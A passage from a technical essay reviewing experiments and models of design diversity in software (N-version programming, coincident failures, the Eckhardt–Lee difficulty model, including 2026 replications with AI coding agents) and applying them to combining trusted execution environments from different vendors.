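Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point, and with some anger, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) dates the reply to 1990.

The main criticism was that the experimenters had not really used N-version programming, because they imposed no development method. Knight and Leveson replied that they had imposed no *single* method, which is different from using none. They said they had followed the process described in Avižienis's papers up to then, in which separate people write separate programs from one specification. Their rules on communication were the same as UCLA's, and some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart and did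 not know each other. Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 inputs only checked whether a program was fit to enter the experiment.

Their programs were good enough that poor quality does not explain the coincident failures. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, much less often than the programs in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates.

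A stricter process would probably have produced fewer shared faults. The later landing experiments each had two, compared with Bishop's eight, although they also had fewer versions in which a fault could repeat. But the best evidence on independence itself comes from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Sixty programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of a different aerospace program, and these versions did not fail independently either. The experiment used a method that Knight and Leveson describe as closely related to UCLA's, and Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team.

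More testing might not have helped much either. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest, plausibly, that if programmers commonly overlook a case, the people who write the tests may overlook it too. Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor changes to the development environment would make little difference. But Avižienis would not have called his changes minor, and nobody had run the same problem under both methods to see whether his changes helped.

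The complaint about students is harder to dismiss, but it applies equally to UCLA. Avižienis stressed that his students had been paid to work full-time, but Knight and Leveson could not see why that would make them less likely to repeat each other's errors, and the reason isn't obvious. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, yet that person's program had failures correlated with those of a Virginia student who had no professional experience. Knight and Leveson also suggested that students might make more random errors than professionals, which would make an experiment with students favor N-version programming. But the first point rests on one programmer, and the second is a guess. The Shape of Code suggests that using students probably does explain why the programs failed as often as they did, since later studies found lower error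 rates.

Evidence from commercial software is mixed. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis on software diversity describes a comparison by Les Hatton and Andy Roberts of nine commercial packages for processing seismic data. The packages disagreed in the first or second decimal place, entirely because of software errors, and the disagreements were not random. But when Ilir Gashi examined bug reports from four commercial and open-source database servers, very few bugs affected more than one product and none affected more than two. The database result favours the critics, and it comes from large products built by professionals, so it is closer to the situation of chip vendors than any classroom exercise. However, it counts faults that users reported, so it cannot establish how often two servers would fail on the same request.

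Avižienis and Lyu also thought Knight and Leveson's problem was too small to leave room for diversity. Its specification was six pages long and the shortest program had 327 lines, compared with 64 pages and at least 1,250 lines for the UCLA landing program. Knight and Leveson answered that a "medium" program has at least 50,000 lines, so both experiments were tiny. They had deliberately kept their specification short by leaving out algorithms and anything else about how to solve the problem. UCLA's was long because it prescribed much of the design, including the exact algorithms for some basic operations and the intermediate values each program had to output. Knight and Leveson thought this made the UCLA versions less diverse than their own.

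That reply is fair, but a detailed design also removes decisions that programmers could get wrong, so it may reduce both shared mistakes and diversity. Knight and Leveson themselves conceded that many faults in large systems arise where components connect, and that a program of a few hundred lines cannot reveal these faults. They thought this mattered less than it seems, because few projects could afford to duplicate more than their most critical functions.

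Joseph raised the narrower objection that a majority vote gives a wrong answer only if the failed versions agree on it. Knight and Leveson responded that a system that has to act but produces no answer has also failed. They added that a second analysis, which voted on each of the 241 results separately, had the same outcome.

### How far one problem can be generalised

The strongest criticism is that all 27 programs solved the same problem, which may have been an unusually bad one for independence. Bishop explains why. Many of the 15 conditions are true if any suitable group of radar points passes a test. If a program misjudges one group but another group passes, the condition is still true and the error stays hidden. The error shows only on inputs where no other group passes. An unrelated error in another program is hidden and exposed by the same inputs, so the two programs tend to fail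 together.

Bishop calls this error masking, and reports that in the launch interceptor problem it could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred. He therefore thinks this problem could be "something of a 'worst case'". Masking alone could explain the overall factor of ten, but it less easily explains versions 8 and 20, which failed together about a thousand times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. It cannot explain the result of Eckhardt and colleagues, because their program left little room for masking.

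Failure rates also depend on the choice of inputs. Knight and Leveson drew theirs from a distribution that staff at Boeing considered realistic for the application. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) took AI-written programs for the same specification and changed how the test generator placed the radar points. Some programs then failed up to 3.9 times as often. Any figure for coincident failures is therefore specific to a set of programs and a pattern of use, and a different pattern could raise or lower it.

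So the factor of ten should not be applied to other systems, least of all to processors. The finding that versions do not fail independently is better supported, because it held with a different problem, different programmers and a stricter process. Researchers still disagree about the rest. Cai, Lyu and Vouk call fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu had been one of the original critics.

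### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Their conclusion was narrower than their critics and some of their admirers suggest. They rejected the assumption of independent failures for this one problem and said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They advised engineers to wait for more evidence before using N-version programming in systems where failure could endanger lives. The wording they quote in their reply limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence.

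They wrote that a system might still reach the reliability it needs by using more versions, provided that the calculation allows for coincident failures. They also noted that hardware engineers do not rely on separate design alone to get rid of common failures. Those engineers look for ways in which several components could fail together, then change the designs to prevent those failures or make them rarer. Avižienis would have agreed with much of that, since the purpose of his process was to find the causes of shared faults.

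The two sides disagreed about who had to produce the evidence. Avižienis was willing to see the method used in commercial aircraft while its central claims were still conjectures, and he warned against a "premature preoccupation with numerical results". Knight and Leveson thought numbers were indispensable. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be extremely rare, which engineers usually take to mean no more than one in a billion flight hours, and nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee a rate close to that.

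## The case that diversity helps even when failures are correlated

Bev Littlewood, Peter Popov and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, accept that versions do not fail independently, but they think it is more useful to ask how much diversity helps. A combination of versions can fall far short of independence and still fail much less often than one version alone. In their 2001 review, they say diversity can clearly be expected to bring some improvement, but they found no agreement about how much. They thought that anyone relying on diversity has to assess how dependent the versions actually are, which is hard.

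The simplest measure is the gain, which is the failure rate of an average single version divided by the failure rate of an average combination. A gain of 1 means the extra versions did not reduce the failure rate.

### What the 1986 programs gained

Knight and Leveson published enough data to work out the gain from diversity for their 27 programs. The programs failed 18,962 times in total, so the average program failed on about 702 of the one million test inputs. The calculation for combinations of programs starts from the number of programs that failed on each input.

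There are 351 ways to choose two programs from 27, and 2,925 ways to choose three. Take an input on which exactly four programs failed. Those four make up six pairs, so six pairs failed completely. They also make up four groups of three that failed completely. Another 138 groups contained two failed programs and one working one (six pairs, each with any of the 23 programs that worked), so 142 groups had at least two failures. The same counting for the other inputs gives:

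| Programs failing on the input | Inputs | Pairs in which both fail | Threes in which at least two fail | Threes in which all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 343 | 3 | 73 | 1 |
| 4 | 242 | 6 | 142 | 4 |
| 5 | 73 | 10 | 230 | 10 |
| 6 | 32 | 15 | 335 | 20 |
| 7 | 12 | 21 | 455 | 35 |
| 8 | 2 | 28 | 588 | 56 |
| Total over all inputs | | 4,550 | 107,324 | 3,213 |
| Average per combination | | 13.0 | 36.7 | 1.1 |

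Each total is the sum of each row's count times its number of inputs. Dividing a total by 351 or 2,925 gives the average number of failures per million inputs, and dividing 702 by that average gives the gain. The last column below shows what the gain would have been if the programs had failed independently, calculated from their individual failure counts.

| Combination | Failures per million inputs | Gain | Gain under independence |
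|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs, both must fail | 13 | 54 | about 1,900 |
| Three programs, any two must fail | 37 | 19 | about 640 |
| Three programs, all must fail | 1.1 | 640 | about 4.5 million |

So the gains were large, but far below what independence would have given. The shortfall grows with the number of programs that must all fail, from a factor of about 36 for two programs to about 7,000 for three. If enclaves behaved like these programs, a 3-of-3 scheme would still be much safer than a 2-of-3 scheme, but an owner who assumed independence would overestimate the safety of the 3-of-3 scheme by far more.

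The factor of 36 differs from the factor of ten in the previous section because the factor of ten comes from counting inputs, and an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or eight. But an input on which eight programs fail makes 28 different pairs fail together. The factor of 36 is the relevant figure for someone who picks two versions at random.

Few pairs match these averages. Of the 162 possible pairs of a Virginia program and an Irvine program, 126 never failed together. In 72 of those 126, at least one program never failed at all. Two pairs, both including version 20, account for more than a third of all joint failures across the 162 pairs.

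The gain also depends on comparing a combination of programs with the *average* single program. Anyone who could have identified one of the six failure-free programs beforehand would not have needed to combine programs by vote.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Three versions cost roughly three times as much to write as one, so the fair comparison is with a single version that receives the whole budget. By the 1990s, Boeing had chosen to rely on one very good program for the 777, while Airbus relied at least partly on diverse ones.

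Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that diverse channels running in parallel are significantly more reliable than even the best single programs, and cost-effective in the long run, especially when failure is expensive. If voting among three ordinary versions reduces failures by a factor of 19, as in the 1986 data, a single version is the better choice only if tripling its budget makes it more than 19 times as reliable. Hatton thought that state-of-the-art development improved on ordinary development by less than diversity did. He also expected the advantage of diversity to grow as the required reliability rose.

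A calculation by Bishop points the same way. He treats the choice as a bet on whether the software has any faults at all. If each version has a probability *p* of being free of faults, and these chances are independent, then the probability that at least two of three versions are fault-free is:

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

At *p* = 50%, the chance of a fault-free majority is also 50%, so three versions are no better than one. At 90%, the risk of not having a fault-free majority is about a third of the risk with a single version, and at 99% it is about a thirtieth. On this argument, diversity helps most when the versions are already good. Bishop therefore saw it as an addition to careful quality control, not a replacement for it.

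The main objection, from Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, is that Hatton's conclusion requires the gain to keep growing as versions improve, even if more slowly than under independence. They tested this on the 1986 data by removing the worst programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. Removing the worst program halved the average failure rate but barely changed the failure rate of a three-way vote, so the gain fell from 19 to 11. It fell to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 59 after ten and 92 after fifteen. These results broadly support Hatton, but only 12 programs were left after fifteen removals, and the figure of 92 rests on about four coincident failures.

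Littlewood and colleagues then looked at the NASA experiment by Eckhardt and colleagues, which tested 20 programs under six conditions that differed in how many sensors had failed. Here the trend was mostly the opposite: the gain was between 2 and 5 in the four conditions that the programs handled best, and 12 and 64 in the two they handled worst. The comparison is rough because the conditions made different demands on the programs, and Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude only that the gain can move in either direction, that the direction is hard to predict, and that Hatton's general claim is therefore not trustworthy. Diversity may well be the better choice on a given project, but an engineer can't assume that it is.

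*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* rejects Hatton's position more firmly. It concedes that N-version programming improves reliability, but argues that the improvement is too small to justify the cost compared with other kinds of fault tolerance. It cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who asked how to divide a limited development budget and found that spending it all on one version was almost always better.

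Sha's argument about budgets is weaker for enclaves than for software, because the owner of an AI model cannot pay Intel three times as much for a better enclave. They have to take the vendors' designs as they are, so the extra cost of diversity is only that of running on several of them. Money saved by using one vendor could still go into checking the program inside the enclave, but it would not fix flaws in the chip. The main uncertainty is therefore how much diversity helps.

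### The same problem, 17 years apart

The NASA programs calculated an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might be faulty. Graduate students wrote them over ten weeks in 1985. Each program had to pass 75 acceptance tests and then another 1,196 before the final run of more than 900,000 tests.

Despite all that testing, groups of three versions that voted still failed on average a quarter as often as a single version, according to Bishop. Voting masked every failure in 60% to 80% of the groups, depending on the operating mode, but reduced failures by a fifth or less in about 10% of them. Bishop blames the small average gain on near-identical faults, which came largely from misunderstanding the specification or the problem. Voting helped more with the aircraft landing programs from Lyu and He's stricter process, where it reduced failures by an average factor of about 13,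 or 58 when the voting system could also correct errors.

In 2002, Cai and colleagues gave the NASA problem to 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong, who worked from a corrected specification and used C instead of the NASA teams' Pascal. Some of the same mistakes still recurred. For example, eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to cut the sensor readings to 12 bits. Acceptance testing caught most of these mistakes, and 30 of the 34 finished programs then passed all of a further 100,000 random tests.

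The other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. Exactly two of them failed on 57 inputs, and three or more never failed on the same input. Independent failures would have produced about 63 coincident failures, so the total shows no excess over independence. That is partly luck, because large deviations in opposite directions cancelled out. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together, compared with about 17 expected. All 57 coincident failures involved version 34, a poor program whose programmers had typed in some intermediate results for particular test cases instead of calculating them.

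Cai and colleagues report that three versions were between 900 and 20,000 times as reliable as one, which is too high. In the simplest form of their calculation, they divide the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three. But a group that votes by majority fails whenever two of its programs fail, and each pair of programs belongs to 32 groups. The average group therefore fails 57 × 32 / 5,984 = 0.30 times in 100,000 inputs, compared with 139 for the average program, so three versions are about 460 times as reliable as one. A pair that fails only when both programs fail is about 1,370 times as reliable. The same error may explain why they report a gain of 80 to 330 for the NASA programs, when Bishop reports 4.

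A gain of 460 is still the best result from any of these experiments. The corrected specification probably explains part of the gain, which would fit Avižienis's view that the specification is the weak point. But only four programs were faulty, so one more careless team could have changed the figure substantially.

### Thousands of programs for one problem

None of these experiments had more than a few dozen versions. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) avoided this limit by using programs from an online programming competition, whose entrants had submitted more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs for just one of those problems.

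For reliable programs, a pair that fails only when both members fail had an average gain of about 100, meaning it failed about 100 times less often than a single program. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, which fits the results from the poor airport scheduling programs at UCLA, but this helps little because two independent programs that each fail half the time would still fail together a quarter of the time. As the programs improved, their remaining faults became more correlated, and van der Meulen concludes that diversity becomes less effective, though the gain itself need not shrink. Independent programs that each fail once in 100,000 runs would have a gain of 100,000, so a gain of 100 is useful but far below what independence would give.

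The entrants came from all over the world, so a shared teacher is unlikely to explain their shared mistakes. In one problem, about 26% of the programs analysed gave the wrong answer whenever the first of two input numbers was larger than the second, because the programmers had not thought to swap the numbers. Mixing programming languages helped only a little. Pascal programmers made almost none of the mistakes in counting loops that C and C++ programmers made, but van der Meulen found no other significant difference between the languages in the kinds of faults.

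The programs were short, from tens to a few hundred lines. The competition did not tell entrants which input had caused a failure, so they could not debug in the usual way. To limit this problem, van der Meulen used each person's first submission that was not completely wrong. These programs had therefore been corrected less than a finished product would be.

### Repeating the 1986 experiment with AI programmers

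In June 2026, Ron and colleagues gave the students' specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models and asked for each program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the same materials as the students, with no hints about algorithms. The acceptance test, the million-input run and the definition of a failure followed the 1986 design.

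Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance test. Of the 21 that did not, 12 were never usable, five crashed and only four gave wrong answers. In the main run, 27 of the 48 never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

That is an excess of 3.7 times, which looks milder than the students' ten. It isn't. In each of the three languages taken separately, the programs failed together on 419 inputs, and the other published totals show why. They fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and one other pair failed together on the remaining ten:

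- There are 17,296 ways to choose three programs from 48. Of these groups, 5,406 contain at least two of the 18.
- Another 46 groups contain the other pair, which makes 5,452 groups that fail at least once. The remaining 11,844 never fail, as Ron and colleagues report.
- The average number of failures per group is then (5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99, which is also the published figure.

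Counted by pairs, the AI programs failed together more than 500 times as often as independence predicts, compared with 36 times for the students.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, a factor of about 3. Under independence, the average would have been about 0.3, since each pair belongs to 46 groups and 115 × 46 / 17,296 ≈ 0.3. Almost no group was close to the actual average, because about 68% never failed and nearly all the rest failed exactly 419 times. No group failed more than 419 times, so voting masked the failures of the rare very bad program, but it did nothing about the mistake that 18 programs shared.

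The shared mistake was in geometry. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle formed by the points has an obtuse angle, but they can be very different when the triangle is long and flat. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would therefore report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

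Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems wrong for the circle mistake, because the question of whether points fit inside a circle is clear enough. The mistake looks more like the students' faults, in which people understood the question but got the geometry wrong. It was also hard to catch, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests.

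Changing the agent or the language did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, 87 paired programs from different agent systems. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may have had more in common than students on opposite coasts. The experiment also used only one program per combination of agent, model and language. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so a repeat would give different numbers.

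Ron and colleagues present their result as confirmation of Hatton's view, and call it the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting did help on average. But none of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed, so choosing that agent, the "one good version" approach Hatton argued against, would have been better than voting among programs picked at random. However, it is difficult to know which agent to choose before running a million tests.

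Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested programs from 12 models on 224 competition problems in five languages. A program or a vote counted as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. Voting among three versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Using five versions raised that share only to 44%. When all three versions came from the same model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible improvement.

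Mixing models helped more than mixing languages, and rewording the request made almost no difference. But no combination beat the best single model, which scored 0.98, while the strongest mixed combination scored 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, and competition problems are small, but their comparison is close to the one Hatton had in mind, and the result counts against his argument.

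### How much the gain varies

| Experiment | Failures per million, average version | Gain, both of two must fail | Gain, any two of three must fail | Gain, all three must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 702 | 54 | 19 | 640 |
| Eckhardt and colleagues | 38 to 28,928, depending on the sensors | – | about 4 | – |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,390 | 1,370 | 460 | no such failures |
| van der Meulen | varied by problem | about 100 | – | – |
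| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 7 | 3 | 20 |

In every experiment, the average combination of versions failed less often than the average single version. This is probably the best-established finding in the literature on design diversity, and it holds whether students, competition entrants or AI agents wrote the versions. In all but the Hong Kong experiment, the gain was far smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently.

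The gain from a three-way vote ranges from 3 to 460, and gains of 4 and 460 both come from the same problem. The number of versions with the same mistake explains much more of this range than the reliability of the individual versions. The AI programs were the most reliable of the three groups with a single overall average but gained the least from voting, and 18 of the 48 shared a mistake. In Hong Kong, every coincident failure involved a single bad program.

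An engineer who has only two or three versions usually cannot tell which of these situations applies. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) reviewed the methods that projects use to make versions more different and found that existing knowledge did not justify any strong general recommendation. Later experiments have added much data, but on balance they have widened the range of plausible gains.

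## Why versions built apart fail on the same inputs

Coincident failures could be bad luck, the result of a bad process, or something to expect from any process. The 1986 data rule out luck, at least for that problem, because chance would have produced only about a tenth as many coincident failures. Avižienis blamed the process and thought stricter rules would remove most shared faults. Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), made the case for expecting coincident failures from any process in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, which appeared six months before Knight and Leveson presented their results. Their mathematical model predicts that versions will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

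### The Eckhardt and Lee model

The model contains two random choices, the input and the program. Inputs occur as often as they do in real use. Eckhardt and Lee treat a team's work as a random draw from all the programs that might have been written for the task, some more likely than others, because nobody knows beforehand which mistakes a team will make.

The difficulty function, *d*(*x*), is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on input *x*. For an aircraft's flight control software, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that landing in severe wind shear would be a difficult input, and level flight in good weather an easy one. The failure rate of a single version is the average difficulty, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

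P(one version fails) = E[*d*(*X*)]

Now suppose that two teams work in complete isolation. On any particular input, the failure of one version says nothing about the other, so both fail with probability *d*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[*d*(*X*)²] = (E[*d*(*X*)])² + Var(*d*(*X*))

The last step uses the definition of variance, which here measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. The squared average is the probability that two versions would fail together if they failed independently. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, separately built versions will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

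For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, meaning that a tenth of all possible versions fail on each of them, and that no version fails on the rest. On average, a version fails on one input in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1). If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But both can fail only on the hard inputs, where each has a one in ten chance of failing, so they fail together on one input in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). That is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent, even though neither team influenced the other.

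When one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Before either version runs, version B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on the next input. If version A fails on that input, it must be one of the hard ones, and B's chance of failing on it is 1 in 10. Eckhardt and Lee make the same point with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks one condition at random for both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

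Two versions can fail on the same input without containing the same mistake, because *d*(*x*) includes every program that fails on *x*, whatever the reason. Consistent with this, Brilliant and colleagues found that unrelated errors in the 1986 programs sometimes caused failures on the same special inputs.

### What the model implies about the gain

If the system fails only when both versions fail, the formula gives a gain of E[*d*] / E[*d*²], which is 1 divided by the average difficulty of the inputs on which failures occur. In the example, those inputs all have a difficulty of 0.1, so the gain is 10.

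This gain does not depend on how rare the hard inputs are. If better development made them ten times rarer but no easier, a single version would fail once in 10,000 demands and a pair once in 100,000, so the gain would still be 10. If the versions failed independently, the gain would have risen from 1,000 to 10,000. This may partly explain why, in the dispute over Hatton's argument, better versions did not reliably bring larger gains.

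As in the 1986 data, assuming independence underestimates the joint failure rate by a larger factor when more versions must fail. Each version in the example fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same as each TEE in the first section's table of key-splitting schemes. If the TEEs behaved like these versions, a 2-of-3 secret would leak about 280 times in a million periods instead of 3, and a 3-of-3 secret would leak 10 times in a million instead of once in a billion.

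Eckhardt and Lee did a similar calculation for a spread of difficulties they thought reasonable, in which no more than a tenth of all versions fail on any input and a single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. They needed 17 versions to get a majority vote below one failure in a billion, compared with five if versions failed independently. If more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, a majority vote on it is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding versions makes a wrong result more likely.

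The development process still matters. The difficulty function depends on how the programs are written, and a clearer specification makes some inputs less difficult. The model also assumes that the teams work completely separately, and a fault leak of the kind Avižienis described would violate that assumption. Littlewood and colleagues think even advocates of design diversity might regard such separation as an unattainable ideal. Avižienis's rules could therefore reduce coincident failures considerably. But isolating the teams can't remove the variance term, so a project that follows the rules perfectly should still have more coincident failures than it would if its versions failed independently.

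### When different methods find different inputs hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to forced diversity. If one team has to use method A and another method B, the two methods have their own difficulty functions, because each makes some programs more likely and others less likely or impossible. On a particular input, both versions fail with probability *d*A(*x*) × *d*B(*x*), and the average is:

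P(both fail) = E[*d*A(*X*)] × E[*d*B(*X*)] + Cov(*d*A(*X*), *d*B(*X*))

The covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If the methods are the same, the covariance equals the variance and the two formulas are the same.

Take the earlier example again, but suppose that each method has its own hard inputs. These make up 1% of demands for each method, and each defeats a tenth of that method's versions. Every version still fails once in 1,000 demands, but the rate of joint failure depends on how far the two sets overlap:

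| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| All | once in 10,000 | positive |
| Half | once in 20,000 | positive |
| A tenth | once in 100,000 | positive |
| A hundredth | once in 1,000,000 | zero |
| None | never | negative |

In the last row, the versions do better than independent versions would. Even independence is a strict requirement, because inputs that are hard for A must be no more likely than other inputs to be hard for B.

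Littlewood and colleagues do not think anyone could justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment where researchers had deliberately planted the errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment rather contrived. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), the covariance can't be negative if a single underlying kind of difficulty drives both functions and neither function falls as that difficulty rises. To do better than independence, a different method therefore has to change *which* inputs are hard.

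The model still supports using different methods. If two A versions fail together as often as two B versions do, a mixed pair fails together no more often than either, and less often if the difficulty functions differ. But the methods have to be about equally good, because choosing a worse one for variety can make a system less reliable. Suppose B versions fail mostly on inputs that A versions handle well, but a fifth of B versions also fail on each of A's hard inputs. An A version and a B version then fail together twice in 10,000 demands, twice as often as two A versions would.

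### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, distinguish three ways of seeking diversity, each with a different best result:

- Separation keeps components away from common causes of failure, for example by isolating the teams or giving each machine its own power supply. The best it can aim for is independence, and designers shouldn't expect to get that, because the components still receive the same inputs.
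- Forced diversity accepts that some influences are common and tries to make the components respond to them differently, for example by requiring different algorithms. In theory this can produce negative correlation or even no joint failures at all, but there is no clear guide to how much it will achieve.
- Tailored diversity uses knowledge of particular weaknesses. A designer might pair two pieces of hardware that are most reliable at different temperatures. The ideal is again no joint failures, and the designer has a specific reason to expect some progress towards it.

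Software projects have rarely tried to tailor their versions to particular kinds of faults. They have usually combined separation with some forced diversity, as Avižienis recommended, and called the result "independent development". Littlewood and Strigini warned in their 2000 review of diversity practices that this phrase causes confusion. Forcing two teams to differ links their work, because what one team may do depends on what the other is doing. Projects that do this give up some independence between the developments in the hope of making the failures less correlated.

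### Does a different method change which inputs are hard?

Feldt (1998), in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, tested the theory with genetic programming, in which a computer generates many programs, then repeatedly keeps the better ones and recombines their parts. The programs controlled a system that stops aircraft on a runway by braking a cable. Feldt created 29 methods by changing settings such as the test cases used during development and the mathematical functions available to the programs. Each method produced 15 programs, and he ran all 435 on the same 10,000 test cases.

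In Feldt's experiment, two programs from the same method failed together on 5.1% of test cases on average, compared with 4.8% for programs from two methods that differed in one setting. The choice of method mattered much more, with the joint failure rate for programs from the same method ranging from 3.7% to 6.4%. Littlewood and Miller's theorem that more diverse methods lead to fewer joint failures assumes that this rate is the same for each method, and Feldt found that the assumption held in no case. He concluded that making design decisions more diverse is not guaranteed to reduce coincident failures. These programs failed far more often than any finished product would, and changing one setting is a mild form of diversity, so the size of the effect may not carry over, although the problem of unequal methods probably does.

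Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, studied a large population of programs and found that some combinations of forced differences reduced joint failures much more than leaving diversity to chance did. But the gains varied a lot between combinations and between programming problems, and they rejected simple rules such as "the more diversity the better".

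Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared failures, either in van der Meulen's competition programs or in the AI-written ones of 2026. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that a language can change how hard it is to count a loop's iterations correctly, but finding the smallest circle around three points requires the same geometry in any language.

Littlewood and Strigini's 2000 review similarly distinguishes between mistakes in the requirements or algorithms, mistakes in writing the code, and faults in the underlying compiler, operating system or processor. Differences at a higher level tend to produce differences lower down, because two algorithms need different code and use the processor differently. The reverse is much less likely. Most engineers think the worst mistakes are in the requirements and algorithms, so they would diversify those first. Littlewood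 and Strigini broadly agree, but don't think designers should neglect the lower levels. They consider different processors absolutely necessary in airliners, because airliner makers have to buy complex chips with notorious bugs and have little or no control over their design.

Even with this advice, the effect of any one decision is hard to predict. Engineers may know which mistakes a method tends to cause, but they seldom know which inputs will turn those mistakes into failures, or how often those inputs will occur. The benefits of several decisions also don't necessarily add up. If different algorithms have already made two teams' problems as different as they can be, different design methods may add nothing.

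### Averages and particular versions

The models describe the average over all the versions that teams might have written, but someone who has to approve a system has particular versions in hand. Littlewood and colleagues show that the formula for a known pair looks almost the same:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(A, B)

Here the covariance depends on which inputs A and B actually fail on, not on how difficult those inputs would be for other programs, so it can be negative even if both teams used the same method. The Eckhardt and Lee model allows individual pairs to differ by chance, so the wide spread between pairs in the 1986 experiment does not contradict it.

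The model also can't supply the average for a new project. Estimating the difficulty of even one input would require many separately written programs, and a project that had them would not need the estimate. In practice, the model is mainly useful for showing that having separate teams do the work doesn't by itself justify multiplying two failure rates together.

An average can also understate the value of diversity. In a hypothetical case from Littlewood and colleagues, a second version only halves the average failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But an assessor who wants 99% confidence could claim only 1 failure in 100 demands for a single version, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the pair. This would happen if the good versions mostly shared the same few faults, while the bad ones also had other faults that differed from version to version. The second version would then mainly be insurance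 against an unusually bad first one, which is worth having for an owner who will build only one system.

### What difficulty could mean for TEEs

Eckhardt and Lee developed their model for software, so applying it to TEEs takes some guesswork. Littlewood and Strigini did something similar for network intrusion detection systems, treating each attack as an input and the chance that a detector misses it as its difficulty. For TEEs, the input could be an attack technique, and its difficulty could be the proportion of all the designs a competent vendor might have produced that are vulnerable to it.

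Some parts of building a secure enclave are probably hard for every vendor. A vendor that lets enclaves share caches with other programs for speed has to deal with side channels, however it encrypts memory. Protecting memory against tampering and replay takes more work than encryption alone, so any vendor may be tempted to do less of it. Firmware is complicated and has a lot of control over the machine, so its bugs can be serious whoever wrote it. If these parts are hard for everyone, designs from different vendors will tend to fail together.

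The vendors use different methods, however, so Littlewood and Miller's version of the model fits them better. A new method may move some of the hard parts and leave others where they were. Isolating part of a program, as SGX does, creates a boundary inside the program that its developers can get wrong. Isolating a whole virtual machine avoids that boundary, but it is less clear why it would make a shared cache any safer.

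Suppose attacks on side channels, memory integrity and firmware are equally common, and 1% of all attacks succeed against each of two TEEs. If the TEEs failed independently, 0.01% of attacks would work on both.

- If one TEE is weak only on side channels and the other only on firmware, no single attack works on both.
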